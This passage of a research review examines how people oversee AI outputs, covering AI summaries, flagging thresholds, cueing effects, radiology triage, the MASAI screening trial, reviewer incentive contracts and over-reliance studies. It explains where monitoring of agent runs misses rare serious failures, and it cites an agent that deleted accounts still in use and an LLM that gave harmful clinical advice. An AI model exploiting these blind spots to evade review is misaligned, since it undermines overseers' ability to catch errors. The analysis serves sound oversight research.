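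Encouragingly, the chatbot users noticed they had learned less. Self-ratings can be misleading, but here they went in the same direction as the quality of the advice, perhaps because the participants could tell how little work they had done. Someone who reads summaries all day and rarely does the research herself may have less basis for judging how well informed she is.

Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Past*, got the opposite result with a different comparison. Their participants all read a finished text about a historical event and then answered factual questions. In the first study, 193 people read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 in either an expert-written blog post or a GPT-4o summary. In the second, about 1,900 people read about that strike and a student protest movement in either Wikipedia articles cut to a similar length or GPT-4o summaries. Readers of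 the AI texts scored about half a standard deviation higher in both studies. Labelling the texts as AI-generated made no significant difference.

The two findings are compatible. Karell and colleagues compared people who read different texts, and suspect that the AI texts did better because they were clearer, with shorter sentences. Melumad and Yun compared reading a synthesis with making one. A clear summary could teach a person more facts than a dense article of the same length, but still leave them with less understanding than an hour of research would. The tests also differed. Karell and colleagues asked for facts immediately after reading, which measures perception. Their readers did just as well when the summary was deliberately given a liberal or conservative slant, but a factual test would not show whether the slant had changed readers' opinions of the strikers.

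A summary may also change how people divide their attention. *When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews* (Wang, Tong and Dong, 2025) reports a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com in which AI summaries led users to read fewer detailed reviews and look at more hotels. Someone choosing a hotel may be better off that way. An overseer who checked more runs in less detail might find a bad run she would otherwise have missed, but she might also look at a bad run and not recognise it because she skipped the detail.

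### Physicians with the chart at hand

The closest of these experiments to real oversight is a small one with physicians. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) asked eight physicians to answer 19 questions about the history of each of eight patients with heart failure. Each physician had only the electronic chart for half of the patients. For the other half, the physician also had an AI summary that cited the notes it was based on, and could open the chart at any time.

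The researchers first listed what a physician needs to know about a patient with heart failure, such as past heart procedures, medication and weight without excess fluid. A model then searched the patient's notes for each item, and a second step turned the results into a readable summary that was also meant to point out inconsistencies between notes.

When physicians had a summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions. Their accuracy was 86.7% and they took 9.45 minutes per patient, compared with 88.1% and 10.30 minutes when they had only the chart. Neither difference was significant. Physicians who used the summary for more of their questions finished faster, but they chose how much to use it, and may have used it more for patients whose summaries were especially good or whose cases were simple.

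These results are imprecise because there were only eight physicians. A rough calculation from the spread of scores across the 59 questionnaires analyzed puts the effect on accuracy between a loss of about five percentage points and a gain of about three, and the effect on time between nearly three minutes saved and about one minute lost. Both ranges are probably too narrow, because the same physicians appear repeatedly in the data. A loss of five points would mean about one more wrong answer per patient, which could matter if the answer concerned a drug the patient must not have.

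The physicians seem to have been selective. They relied on the summary alone for 82.7% of questions about heart procedures but only 27.6% of questions about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common class of heart drugs. They might have been more careful where a mistake would be dangerous, or the summaries might have covered that subject poorly. Some physicians reported inaccuracies or missing information that lowered their trust. Accuracy was 88.0% when they used the summary and 86.4% when they relied on the chart. But they chose which to use, and may have used the chart for the harder questions.

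Most of the questions tested perception, since they asked for facts that were somewhere in the record. A few may have required comprehension, for example where notes gave conflicting doses. Physicians also rated the summaries least favourably on how they brought out this kind of ambiguous or inconsistent information, and saw room for improvement in 37.9% of the ratings.

### When does a summary do no harm?

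The experiments differ in several ways that could explain why some found harm and others did not.

| Experiment | Error in the summary | Test questions shaped the summary | Source at hand | Level of awareness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident video | One wrong sign | No | No | Perception | Much worse recall |
| Product reviews | Shift of tone | No | No | None directly | More willing to buy |
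| Chatbot or web search | None planted | No | Follow-up questions allowed | Mostly comprehension | Thinner advice |
| Historical events | None planted | In the first study | No | Perception | Better recall |
| Heart-failure charts | Some, not planted | Probably, through the list of items | Yes | Mostly perception | No clear change |

None of them measured projection, the third level. Researchers could test this by asking the physicians which patients were likely to get worse overnight and comparing their answers with what happened.

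Errors in the summary explain part of the pattern. The accident experiment gives the strongest evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned who read the wrong sign. But accuracy does not rule out harm, since Melumad and Yun found thinner advice even when both groups had the same facts. The physicians' accuracy also did not clearly fall, even though some of their summaries had errors or gaps.

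The physicians may have stayed accurate because they could check the chart. They went beyond the summary for about three questions in ten, and if those were the questions where it was wrong or incomplete, their checking would explain the result. Verma and colleagues could not test this, because every physician had the chart in both conditions. A third condition, with the summary but no chart, would show how much the chart contributed. If accuracy stayed near 87%, the summaries would be good enough by themselves for these questions. If it dropped to, say, 75%, accuracy would depend on physicians continuing to check the chart, which they might do less on a busy ward than in a study.

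How much people learn from an AI summary probably also depends on whether the test questions were known when it was written. In the first study by Karell and colleagues, the prompt for the AI summary included the test questions and their answers. The second study left these out and found an advantage of the same size, so the prompt is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the researchers used only questions that could be answered from every version of the text, so an AI summary could not lose points by omitting something. The result is good evidence that people absorb what an AI summary contains, but the study did not test what they miss when a summary leaves something out.

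Klopukh's master's thesis, *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension*, found that study guides written by ChatGPT were no better overall than rereading the original passages. Interactive guides, in which students filled in blanks, improved scores on the questions that matched the blanks. The interactive guides also made students less overconfident, perhaps because having to produce an answer showed them what they did not know.

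The list of heart-failure items worked for the physicians because heart failure is a familiar disease and specialists know what to ask about it. A company could also list items that its AI agents' summaries must include. If every summary of a deletion task had been required to state the most recent login among the deleted accounts, the overseer would have seen that some of them were still in use. But the company would have had to think of that requirement beforehand, and then it could also have told the agent to check the logins before deleting anything.

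## What happens to the items a ranking or flag does not pick out?

When an overseer cannot open every record, how much she misses depends on how well the system separates serious items from harmless ones and on how rare the serious ones are. She has no easy way to find out how much she has missed.

### The arithmetic of flags

Suppose the overseer of the 1,000 daily agent runs has a system that flags 80% of the serious runs (its sensitivity) and 5% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). On a day with ten serious runs, it flags eight of them and about 50 of the 990 harmless ones. She reads all 58 flagged runs, finds that 14% of them are serious, and has time to read 22 more.

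Eight serious runs a day is far more than she would find by reading at random. But the other two are somewhere among the 942 runs without a flag. If she picks her 22 extra records at random from those, her chance of opening at least one of the two is

1 − (920/942) × (919/941) ≈ 4.6%

or about one day in 22. To have an even chance, she would need to read 276 of them.

It still makes sense for her to skip any particular unflagged run. About one in 471 unflagged runs is serious, compared with one in 100 of all runs, so the absence of a flag is good evidence that a run is harmless. But over a working year, the runs she skips include about 500 serious ones.

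The numbers change as serious runs become rarer, even if the system works exactly as before.

| Serious runs per 1,000 | Flagged runs | Flags that are right | Serious runs without a flag | Chance that her spare readings find one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 88 | 46% | 10 | No time to spare |
| 10 | 58 | 14% | 2 | 4.6% |
| 5 | 54 | 7% | 1 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 51 | 1.6% | 0.2 | 0.6% |

Nearly all runs are harmless in every row, so the number of false alarms hardly changes. If the agents improve and serious runs fall from ten a day to one, the overseer still has almost as many flags to read, and 98% of them are wrong. If she judged the system by how often its flags were right, she would conclude that it had got worse.

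*Self generated expectations of hazard prevalence affect virtual search and rescue* (Tai, 2026) describes the low-prevalence effect, a robust finding that people miss targets more often when the targets are rare. Searchers may demand stronger evidence before reporting a target, or stop looking too soon. Someone sampling unflagged runs would come across a serious one about once in 471 records and might well read it without recognising it, which the 4.6% figure does not account for.

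Lowering the threshold for a flag to catch the last two runs could reduce the number of serious runs she finds. Suppose it raises sensitivity to 90% but doubles the false-positive rate to 10%. The system now flags nine serious runs and 99 harmless ones. She can read only 80 of these 108, and without scores to choose by, she will find between six and seven serious runs on average, fewer than before. With the scores, she could read the highest-scoring runs first and do at least as well as she did with the old threshold.

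### Why the flagged runs do not show how many others were serious

An overseer who reads only flagged runs sees 58 flags and finds eight serious problems a day. The flag could have caught eight of 10 serious runs, a sensitivity of 80%, or eight of 40, a sensitivity of 20%, in which case she misses 32 a day. She can't tell which from the flagged runs alone. She needs another source for either the total number of serious runs or the sensitivity, and can then calculate the other.

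Trends are just as ambiguous. If she starts finding four serious runs a day instead of eight, the agents may have become safer, or they may have begun to fail in ways the system does not detect. The developer's sensitivity figure may not settle the question, because it comes from test cases already known to be serious. If the company collected those cases from past flags and error reports, they would include few silent failures like the deletion run, and the true sensitivity would be lower than the figure.

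Reading unflagged runs at random does provide an estimate of how many serious runs are missed, but slowly. At 22 a day, she reads 440 in a month of 20 working days and can expect to find about one serious run. In 39% of such months she would find none, which would still be compatible with six missed runs a day. After a year and 5,500 readings, she could expect to have found about 12, enough to estimate that between one and four are missed each day.

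Runs that scored just below the threshold would probably be a better place to look for problems. If one of the two missed runs were among the next 100 scores, she would find it on 22% of days by reading 22 of those runs. But she couldn't use that sample to estimate how many serious runs the system misses overall, and it would never include the deletion run at number 600.

### How marks change what people look at

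The arithmetic covers only which records she opens. Marks can also change how she searches within a record, for instance if the system highlights one suspicious step in a log of several hundred. Psychologists have studied this with target cueing, in which a display shows people where a target probably is.

Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, had 16 people, half of them Army personnel, search hilly terrain in a room-sized virtual environment for tanks, soldiers and land mines. A simulated helmet display showed an arrow towards every tank and half of the mines, but never towards a soldier. On one trial in ten, the terrain also contained a nuclear device close to a tank or soldier, which the display never marked. Participants knew that reporting the device took priority over everything else, and it contrasted more with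 the background than the other targets did.

Mines were the only target that appeared both with and without arrows, and participants found them much faster with arrows. But participants found the nuclear device on only 53% of trials when it was near a marked tank, compared with 72% when it was near an unmarked soldier.

People missed more than a quarter of the devices even without an arrow, so much of this failure had other causes. Tanks also look different from soldiers, so cueing may not explain the whole 19-percentage-point gap. And each trial ended once the participant reported one object, so someone whom an arrow led straight to a tank had little time to notice anything else. That rule makes the experiment a less pure test of attention but a closer match to office work, where an overseer with a long queue may close a log as soon as she has dealt with the highlighted step.

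In a later experiment by Yeh and Wickens, *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), 16 military personnel piloted an unmanned aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets. Cues helped them find expected targets but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were stronger when the cues were always right than when they were right 75% of the time. Cues may not always make people miss other targets, though. *Enhancing visual search performance*, a dissertation with three experiments on displays ranging from a desktop screen to virtual reality, found that cues improved search in all three, but found only a trend towards missing the unmarked, high-priority target.

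Most of these experiments recorded whether people found a target but not where they looked. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) used eye tracking to record where participants looked. They had up to five seconds to decide whether a mould of 81 chocolate bars contained a faulty one. Before each mould, a message gave a simulated AI's verdict, "faulty" or "okay". In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the verdict was "faulty". The verdict and box were right 70% of the time.

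The table gives the share of wrong decisions in the second of two experiments, which had 30 participants and used only hard-to-see faults.

| What the AI did | Message only | Message and box |
|---|---|---|
| Found the fault and marked it correctly | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Said "faulty" but marked the wrong bar | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Missed the fault | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Correctly said "okay" | 2.8% | 2.2% |
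| Raised a false alarm | 9.5% | 6.7% |

In the second row, the AI's verdict was correct in both conditions, but adding a misplaced box to the message nearly doubled participants' errors. When the AI missed the fault, neither condition showed a box, and the difference between their error rates (43.1% and 50.9%) was not significant. Averaged over both conditions, participants were wrong 42% of the time when the box was or would have been misplaced and 47% when the AI missed the fault.

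The eye movements suggest why misplaced boxes did so much harm. When one was on the screen, participants spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould instead of 2.6, and looked at the real fault on 54% of trials instead of 75%. Many apparently checked the marked bar, saw nothing wrong with it and concluded that the whole mould was fine. A box gives people a convenient place to stop searching. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) note in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* that people find it hard to know when a search is complete because they have no clear memory of where they have already looked.

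Overall, the boxes still helped, cutting errors from 24.3% to 12.5% across all trials. That average depends on the mix of trials, however, and two thirds of the moulds were faulty, a higher share than in most oversight. If only 1% of runs had serious problems, an overseer might search even less after finding that a mark was wrong.

A mark can also affect people's judgement of something they have already found. In an experiment reported in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, participants were more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign mass when the computer had put its mark in the wrong place. One remedy is to search first and see the marks afterwards. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* found that this order led to fewer missed cancers overall, with no increase in false alarms. However, people missed more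 of the cancers that the computer had marked correctly, 11% instead of 6%.

### False alarms and misses do different damage

The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance with a warning system, which means acting when it gives a warning, from reliance on it, which means holding back when it gives none. False alarms should mainly weaken compliance. An overseer who has read 50 harmless flagged runs today may only skim tomorrow's flags, and if she stops reading half of them, she will find four serious runs a day instead of eight. Discovering a miss should mainly weaken reliance, because she can no longer assume that an unflagged run is fine.

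The two effects are not fully separate. In *On the independence of compliance and reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley gave students a tracking task and an imperfect alarm for a second task. Frequent false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while frequent misses seemed to affect only reliance. False alarms also harmed overall performance more than misses did. Perhaps people who have seen an alarm go off for no reason stop trusting it even when it is quiet.

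A false alarm does less harm when people can check it quickly. In the chocolate experiment, the boxes made people about a second faster on false alarms and no less accurate, because they could look at the marked bar and see that it was intact. A flag on an agent run that points to one deleted account might take a minute to dismiss, while a bare flag on a log of several thousand lines could take most of an hour. But the more precise flag also risks causing the tunnel vision seen with the misplaced boxes.

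After missing a serious run that wasn't flagged, an overseer may feel she should search more widely. She would be right to doubt the system, but she can do little about it alone. She can read only 80 runs a day, and a flagged run is about 65 times as likely to be serious as an unflagged one, so each reading she moves from flagged to unflagged runs will probably reduce the number of serious runs she finds.

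She also comes across about 50 false alarms a day and can complain about every one, but she learns of a miss only if a customer complains or she happens to open the right record. A company that adjusts its threshold in response to user feedback will therefore tend to raise it. The flags would then be right more often and the overseer would be happier, but more of the serious runs would go unread. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) reports that well-designed alerts can significantly improve hazard detection and that badly designed ones can lead to complacency or alert fatigue. A company would need to count its misses as well as its false alarms to tell which kind it has.

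### AI-ordered worklists in radiology

Radiology departments have used AI to reorder their queues of scans for several years. Many hospitals still read scans in order of arrival, according to *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, and the referring doctor's note on urgency is often incomplete or vague. Software that recognises a brain haemorrhage on a scan can move it to the top of the queue.

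Scans that move up the queue can be read much sooner. A review, *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, cites a hospital deployment in which the median time to detect a brain haemorrhage fell from 512 minutes to 19. *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI* reports that the median reporting time for unexpected lung clots in cancer patients fell from several days to 91 minutes. It also cites a much smaller drop, from 75 minutes to 69, for haemorrhage reports in emergency settings. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* found significantly shorter delays for outpatients and inpatients but not for emergency cases. Emergency gains are probably smaller because staff already read those scans quickly.

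Moving some scans up a queue makes the others wait longer, because it doesn't add any reading time. Suppose 100 scans are waiting, each takes six minutes to read, and the software moves ten of them to the front. In order of arrival, the average wait is 297 minutes. After the change, it is 27 minutes for the ten flagged scans and 327 for the other 90. The extra 30 minutes matters little if those 90 patients are well. But suppose five of the 100 patients have a haemorrhage and the software flags only four of them. The average wait for the five falls from 297 minutes to 87, which would look very good in an evaluation, but the patient it missed can expect to wait half an hour longer than without the software.

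There is little evidence on that fifth patient. The figure of 91 minutes for lung clots, for example, covers only the scans that the software flagged correctly, so it leaves out any clots the software missed. Hospitals could use data they already have to compare how long patients with an unflagged haemorrhage or clot waited before and after the software arrived. Their delay is at least limited because a radiologist eventually reads every scan in the queue, whereas the overseer of the 1,000 runs never reads them all.

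### The MASAI trial

The best evidence that AI sorting can work comes from a Swedish breast cancer screening trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). The trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the European standard, in which two radiologists read every scan.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe software that gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 9 or less, and two read each scan that scored 10 (7.2% of the total). The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scans scoring 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, but it hid the marks until the radiologists turned them on, which they were instructed to do only at the end of their reading.

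| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists in the AI group detected 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and false positives did not rise significantly. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women had found a smaller increase in detection, which just missed statistical significance. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have become better at working with the software as the trial went on.

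The last row of the table, on interval cancers, gives the most direct evidence of what the sorting missed. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) reported the final count, the trial's main outcome, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times that in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of that interval is below the limit of 1.20 that the researchers had set in advance, so they could conclude that AI-supported screening was not unacceptably worse, but not that it was better. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the count, 82 against 93, but chance could easily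 explain a difference of 11.

The trial also reports that sensitivity rose significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%. Sensitivity here is the share of screen-detected and interval cancers combined that were found at screening, which was 338 of 420 in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the control group. The groups were randomly chosen and almost the same size, so they should have had about the same number of cancers to find, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. The AI presumably found some of these earlier than the control group's next screening would have. Others may have grown too slowly ever to cause trouble. Reassuringly, the AI group had no more low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts than the control group. But 33 of its 53 additional invasive cancers were of the lowest grade, so the higher sensitivity is better evidence of more detection than of fewer harmful misses.

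The trial also doesn't isolate the effect of sorting, because the radiologists had the scores and marks as well. Hernström and colleagues hoped the scores would make radiologists slower to recall women with low-risk scans and less likely to overlook a cancer in high-risk ones. The radiologists didn't simply follow the software. Their instructions were to recall every woman whose scan was in the roughly 1% with the highest scores, except for obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 38.9% of that group.

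Results elsewhere are mostly similar, though few come from randomised trials. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites a German study of more than 460,000 women in which the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. In another Swedish trial, AI replaced one of the two radiologists and the detection rate hardly changed. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculates a combined estimate from this trial, MASAI and a Korean study but advises against using it because the three tested different things.

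### Why sorting could work there

In MASAI, a scan with a low score was read by one radiologist instead of two, and that radiologist could recall the woman whatever the software had found. To match this, the overseer of the 1,000 runs would have to read every run once and the riskiest 7% twice. That makes 1,072 readings a day, more than 13 times what she has time for. Her system uses the score to decide whether anyone reads a run at all, so MASAI is not evidence that her system is safe.

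The developers had also tested the score on large numbers of past scans before the trial, and breast cancer looks much the same from one year to the next. Even so, the software gave a score of 10 to 7.2% of scans in the trial, although it was calibrated to give that score to about a tenth. The tasks of AI agents change far more quickly, so a score that worked for refunds may mean little for account deletions a few months later.

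Agent oversight most obviously lacks a way to find out what it missed. When a radiologist clears a woman who has cancer, the tumour usually causes symptoms eventually, a pathologist confirms it, and the diagnosis goes into a regional registry. The MASAI researchers could therefore count cancers in women who had not been recalled, including those with low scores. A company could do something similar by recording every customer complaint, reversed payment and restored account for a month after each run and matching it to the run's score. These records would soon reveal accounts the agent had deleted, but probably not refunds that were too large, since customers have little reason to report them.

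## When do overseers check, and when do they over-rely?

An overseer can usually open the record behind an AI's output, but reading it takes time and mostly confirms that the AI was right. A check pays off only if the output is wrong and the check would reveal the error. Let p be the probability that the output is wrong, d the probability that a check reveals the error, L the loss that catching it prevents, and c the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile if

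p × d × L > c

Suppose a check costs $1 and reveals 80% of errors, and catching an error saves $50. The overseer should check whenever the error probability is above 1/(0.8 × 50), or 2.5%. With an AI that is wrong 3% of the time, she checks everything, and 0.6% of outputs still contain an error afterwards. If the developer improves the AI so that it is wrong only 2% of the time, a check costs more than it saves on average, so she stops checking. Then 2% of outputs contain an error, more than three times as many as before.

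By this standard she has done nothing wrong, because the total loss per output, including her effort, falls from 1.3 to 1.0. But the loss from errors alone rises from 0.3 to 1.0, and customers or patients may bear most of it.

She also has to estimate p from experience. After 100 outputs without a visible error, she might reasonably put it at about 1%. But she sees few errors unless she looks for them, so if she checks less, she will tend to overestimate the AI's reliability and see even less reason to check.

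### Paying someone to look for rare errors

If an overseer bears little of the loss from missed errors, her employer can try to motivate her to check by paying for accuracy. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's argument that this gets more expensive as AI improves. When the AI rarely fails, a reviewer who approves everything is almost as accurate as one who reads every record, so the reward for accuracy has to be very large to make reading them worth the effort. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

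Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. In their model, a reviewer chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, which costs her c(e), and she corrects an AI error with probability q(e). Her work is wrong only if the AI errs and she misses it, so her accuracy is 1 − p(1 − q(e)). If she earns R for each correct output, she increases her effort until a little more of it would cost as much as it earns:

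R × p × q′(e) = c′(e)

If q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, the overseer's effort is Rp. For her to catch half of the AI's errors, the employer must pay her R = 0.5/p per correct output. That is 5 if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, 50 if it is wrong 1% of the time and 500 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. Her effort cost is only 0.125 in each case.

The result depends on pay never falling below zero. If the employer could fine her for each error she let through, the expected cost of employing her would not rise as the AI improved. But with an AI that is wrong 1% of the time, the fine would have to be 50, more than 100 times her basic pay for the output. Few people would accept such a contract, though the threat of losing a job or a medical licence may have a similar effect.

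Yin and colleagues also show that no pay scheme based only on accuracy can avoid the problem entirely. But as the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, the minimum payment they prove rises a hundredfold for a flat rate per correct output, and only threefold for accuracy-based schemes in general with a reviewer who is indifferent to risk. A well-designed bonus might therefore cost far less than the flat rate.

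According to Wharton, a company facing this paradox may rationally accept occasional failures, delay using the AI, or even prefer a less reliable one that keeps people engaged. A better option, if available, is an AI with predictable weaknesses. An overseer who knows that the AI tends to fail on account deletions can check those and skip the refunds.

Another remedy, proposed by Yin and colleagues, is to plant errors in the AI's answers on a small random share of tasks and pay the reviewer a bonus for each one she corrects. Her effort then depends on the bonus and the share of planted errors, and no longer on how good the AI is. In the simple case, planting errors in 5% of tasks and paying 10 for each correction would again lead her to catch half of all errors, at an expected cost of 0.25 per task. This works only if she cannot tell planted errors from natural ones. She might also become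 good at finding only the kinds of error that are planted.

### Deciding not to look, or failing to notice

The contracting argument attributes missed errors to a decision to save effort, while Parasuraman and Manzey's model in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* attributes them to competition for attention. In this model, an overseer may intend to check and still not do it, or look at the right line of a log without taking it in.

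The two accounts imply different remedies. If effort is the problem, overseers should check more when they get a bonus for finding errors or when checks are quicker to do. An overseer with spare time but nothing at stake would still skip the records. If attention is the problem, taking other work off her desk should help even if her pay stays the same, and a bonus should do little if her attention is already full. Under both accounts, overseers should check a more reliable AI less, so observing that decline doesn't show which is right. Observing the effect of workload alone doesn't either, because checking takes time from other duties, and so a busy overseer should also check less under the effort account. An experiment to distinguish the two would have to vary pay and workload separately.

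In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed résumés with the help of a better or a worse AI. Those with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé and made worse assessments. They also did not improve over time, while those with the worse AI did. The effort account predicts these results, but drifting attention would have produced much the same ones.

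Some of the findings in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) fit the attentional account better. Spatola found that people relied more over time on aids that gave direct answers, and later missed even obvious errors. An obvious error takes almost no effort to detect, so the wish to save effort explains these misses only if people had stopped looking at the outputs altogether.

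Another explanation, from Alberdi (2009), is that apparent complacency often comes from making decisions under uncertainty. How someone uses a computer's advice depends on the case and on their skill. A doctor who can't tell whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour may reasonably give the computer's opinion some weight, and will sometimes be wrong because of it. A bonus or a lighter workload wouldn't help much in such a case.

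### Following wrong advice

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested how people use GPT-5-mini's suggestions on questions where the model was least confident. The questions ranged from reading comprehension to detecting deception. Participants saw the two answers the model considered most likely, each with a brief explanation, and then gave their own.

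| Share of correct human answers | Unaided | With two suggestions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points |
| Model wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points (not significant) |

The researchers interpret this difference as over-reliance, but the table alone doesn't establish that. A suggestion naturally helps more when it is right, and on average people were no less accurate with a wrong model than with no model.

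Results on individual questions give better evidence. On 15 questions, both suggestions were wrong and most people who saw them answered incorrectly, though most unaided people answered correctly. Some of these questions required tedious work, such as evaluating deeply nested logical expressions, which people could avoid by accepting a suggestion. Suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for example by giving people a specific idea to look for in a long text. Both patterns fit the cost-benefit account.

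Participants adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. But 22% of those who adopted a suggestion when the model was wrong still answered correctly, presumably because they had picked its second answer. So when the model was wrong, participants followed a wrong suggestion about 48% of the time. The participants were members of the public, and specialists might have rejected more of the wrong suggestions.

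Clinicians treating real patients also followed bad advice. At 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, staff could press a button in the medical record to get advice from GPT-4o. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 of these consultations from 2024. The physicians found potentially harmful recommendations in 115. In 67 of those, the recommendations reached the final record, fully in 25 and partly in 42. Follow-up found no patients who had come to harm as a result.

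Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. Much of this difference may reflect a tendency to leave the notes alone rather than an inability to tell the two apart. Clinicians made no changes in response to the AI in 62% of consultations. Beneficial advice usually required a change, so it had no effect on a clinician who made none, while harmful advice often required no change. In an audit of the cases that reviewers had flagged as major, most involved an omission by the AI, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who ignored such advice would leave the error in the record and appear to have followed it.

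The audit also found that many of these cases were judgement calls. It covered only the 37 major concerns, not the 78 minor ones, so it can't show how much of the 58% was really adoption. The AI's agreement could still do harm if it makes a clinician more confident in a wrong treatment.

### Overriding wrong scores

The best evidence that people can resist an AI's errors in real work comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 they began to see a computer-generated risk score from 1 to 20, but a technical fault sometimes made the score wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the ones they should have seen.

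Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been justified, because more than half of the investigated cases whose score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

Staff were worse at recognising scores that were too high. The highest-risk cases had a "mandatory" label, and not investigating one required a supervisor's approval. Staff investigated 66% of all the cases with this label and 57% of those that had it by mistake, so they overrode 43% of the mistaken labels despite the extra step. Some of the mislabelled cases they investigated may have deserved it for other reasons. Before the tool arrived, staff investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the label, and afterwards 71%, so they had not simply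 ignored the tool.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest it helped that staff could still see the underlying records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Checking also took unusually little extra work, because staff already had to consider what the caller had told them. The call gave them evidence that the score did not include. The overseer of the 1,000 agent runs has no such independent source. People hired after the score was introduced might also rely on it more.

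A randomised trial in China found no sign that AI reports changed what specialists wrote. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. A chatbot interviewed some of the patients before their appointments and wrote a report with their history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The researchers checked whether a classifier could distinguish the specialists' notes on these patients from their notes on the others. It did little better than guessing (an F1 score of 0.57, P = 0.81). They also found no significant differences in the sections on history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment.

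This is good evidence that the reports did not change the specialists' notes overall, but weaker evidence that the specialists would have caught a wrong report. The reports explicitly contradicted the notes in only 3% to 6% of cases. In most of the remaining cases the two agreed, and in the others the specialist had left the section blank. A specialist who followed the reports would therefore often have written much the same thing.

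Specialists read each report for only about 15 seconds, yet their consultations averaged 3.1 minutes instead of 4.4. Of the specialists who found the chatbot useful, 78% valued it for collecting the patient's history. Some probably asked fewer questions because the report already had the answers. That would also be reliance, and it would be hard to detect in the notes even if an answer was wrong.

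### Warnings and responsibility

Organisations often try to prevent over-reliance by telling people that the AI makes mistakes or that they are responsible for the decision. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested both messages on 93 people, mostly psychology students. Participants used a dashboard with AI ratings to choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the AI had overrated two applicants and underrated one. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

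People who checked the main applicant pages more, as measured by time, clicks and visits, tended to make more correct choices (correlations of 0.28 to 0.49). But the experiment did not show that checking caused the better choices, because careful people may both read more and judge better.

The warning about errors changed how people checked but not how well they chose. For the first job, the warned group visited about 15 detailed pages on average, compared with eight in the control group. But they spent less time on the applicants' pages overall, about 230 seconds compared with 310 when the average times are added up. For the second job, the total times were nearly equal. The warned participants seem to have spread their time more thinly, which might explain why they chose no better. They still rated their own decisions higher, at 4.26 out of 5 compared with 3.72. All groups averaged more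 than four correct choices out of five, so a harder task might have shown a benefit from the warning.

Another group read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their reasoning. They reported feeling more responsible, but they did not check more or choose better. An earlier flight-simulator experiment that Kupfer and colleagues cite, however, found that responsibility reduced automation bias. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that the control group may have felt responsible already, because people in any experiment expect someone to judge their performance. Responsibility may also work better when people have to answer for how they made a decision than when they answer only for its result. In the cost-benefit account, a notice about responsibility changes behaviour only if people believe that a missed error will have bad consequences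 for them.

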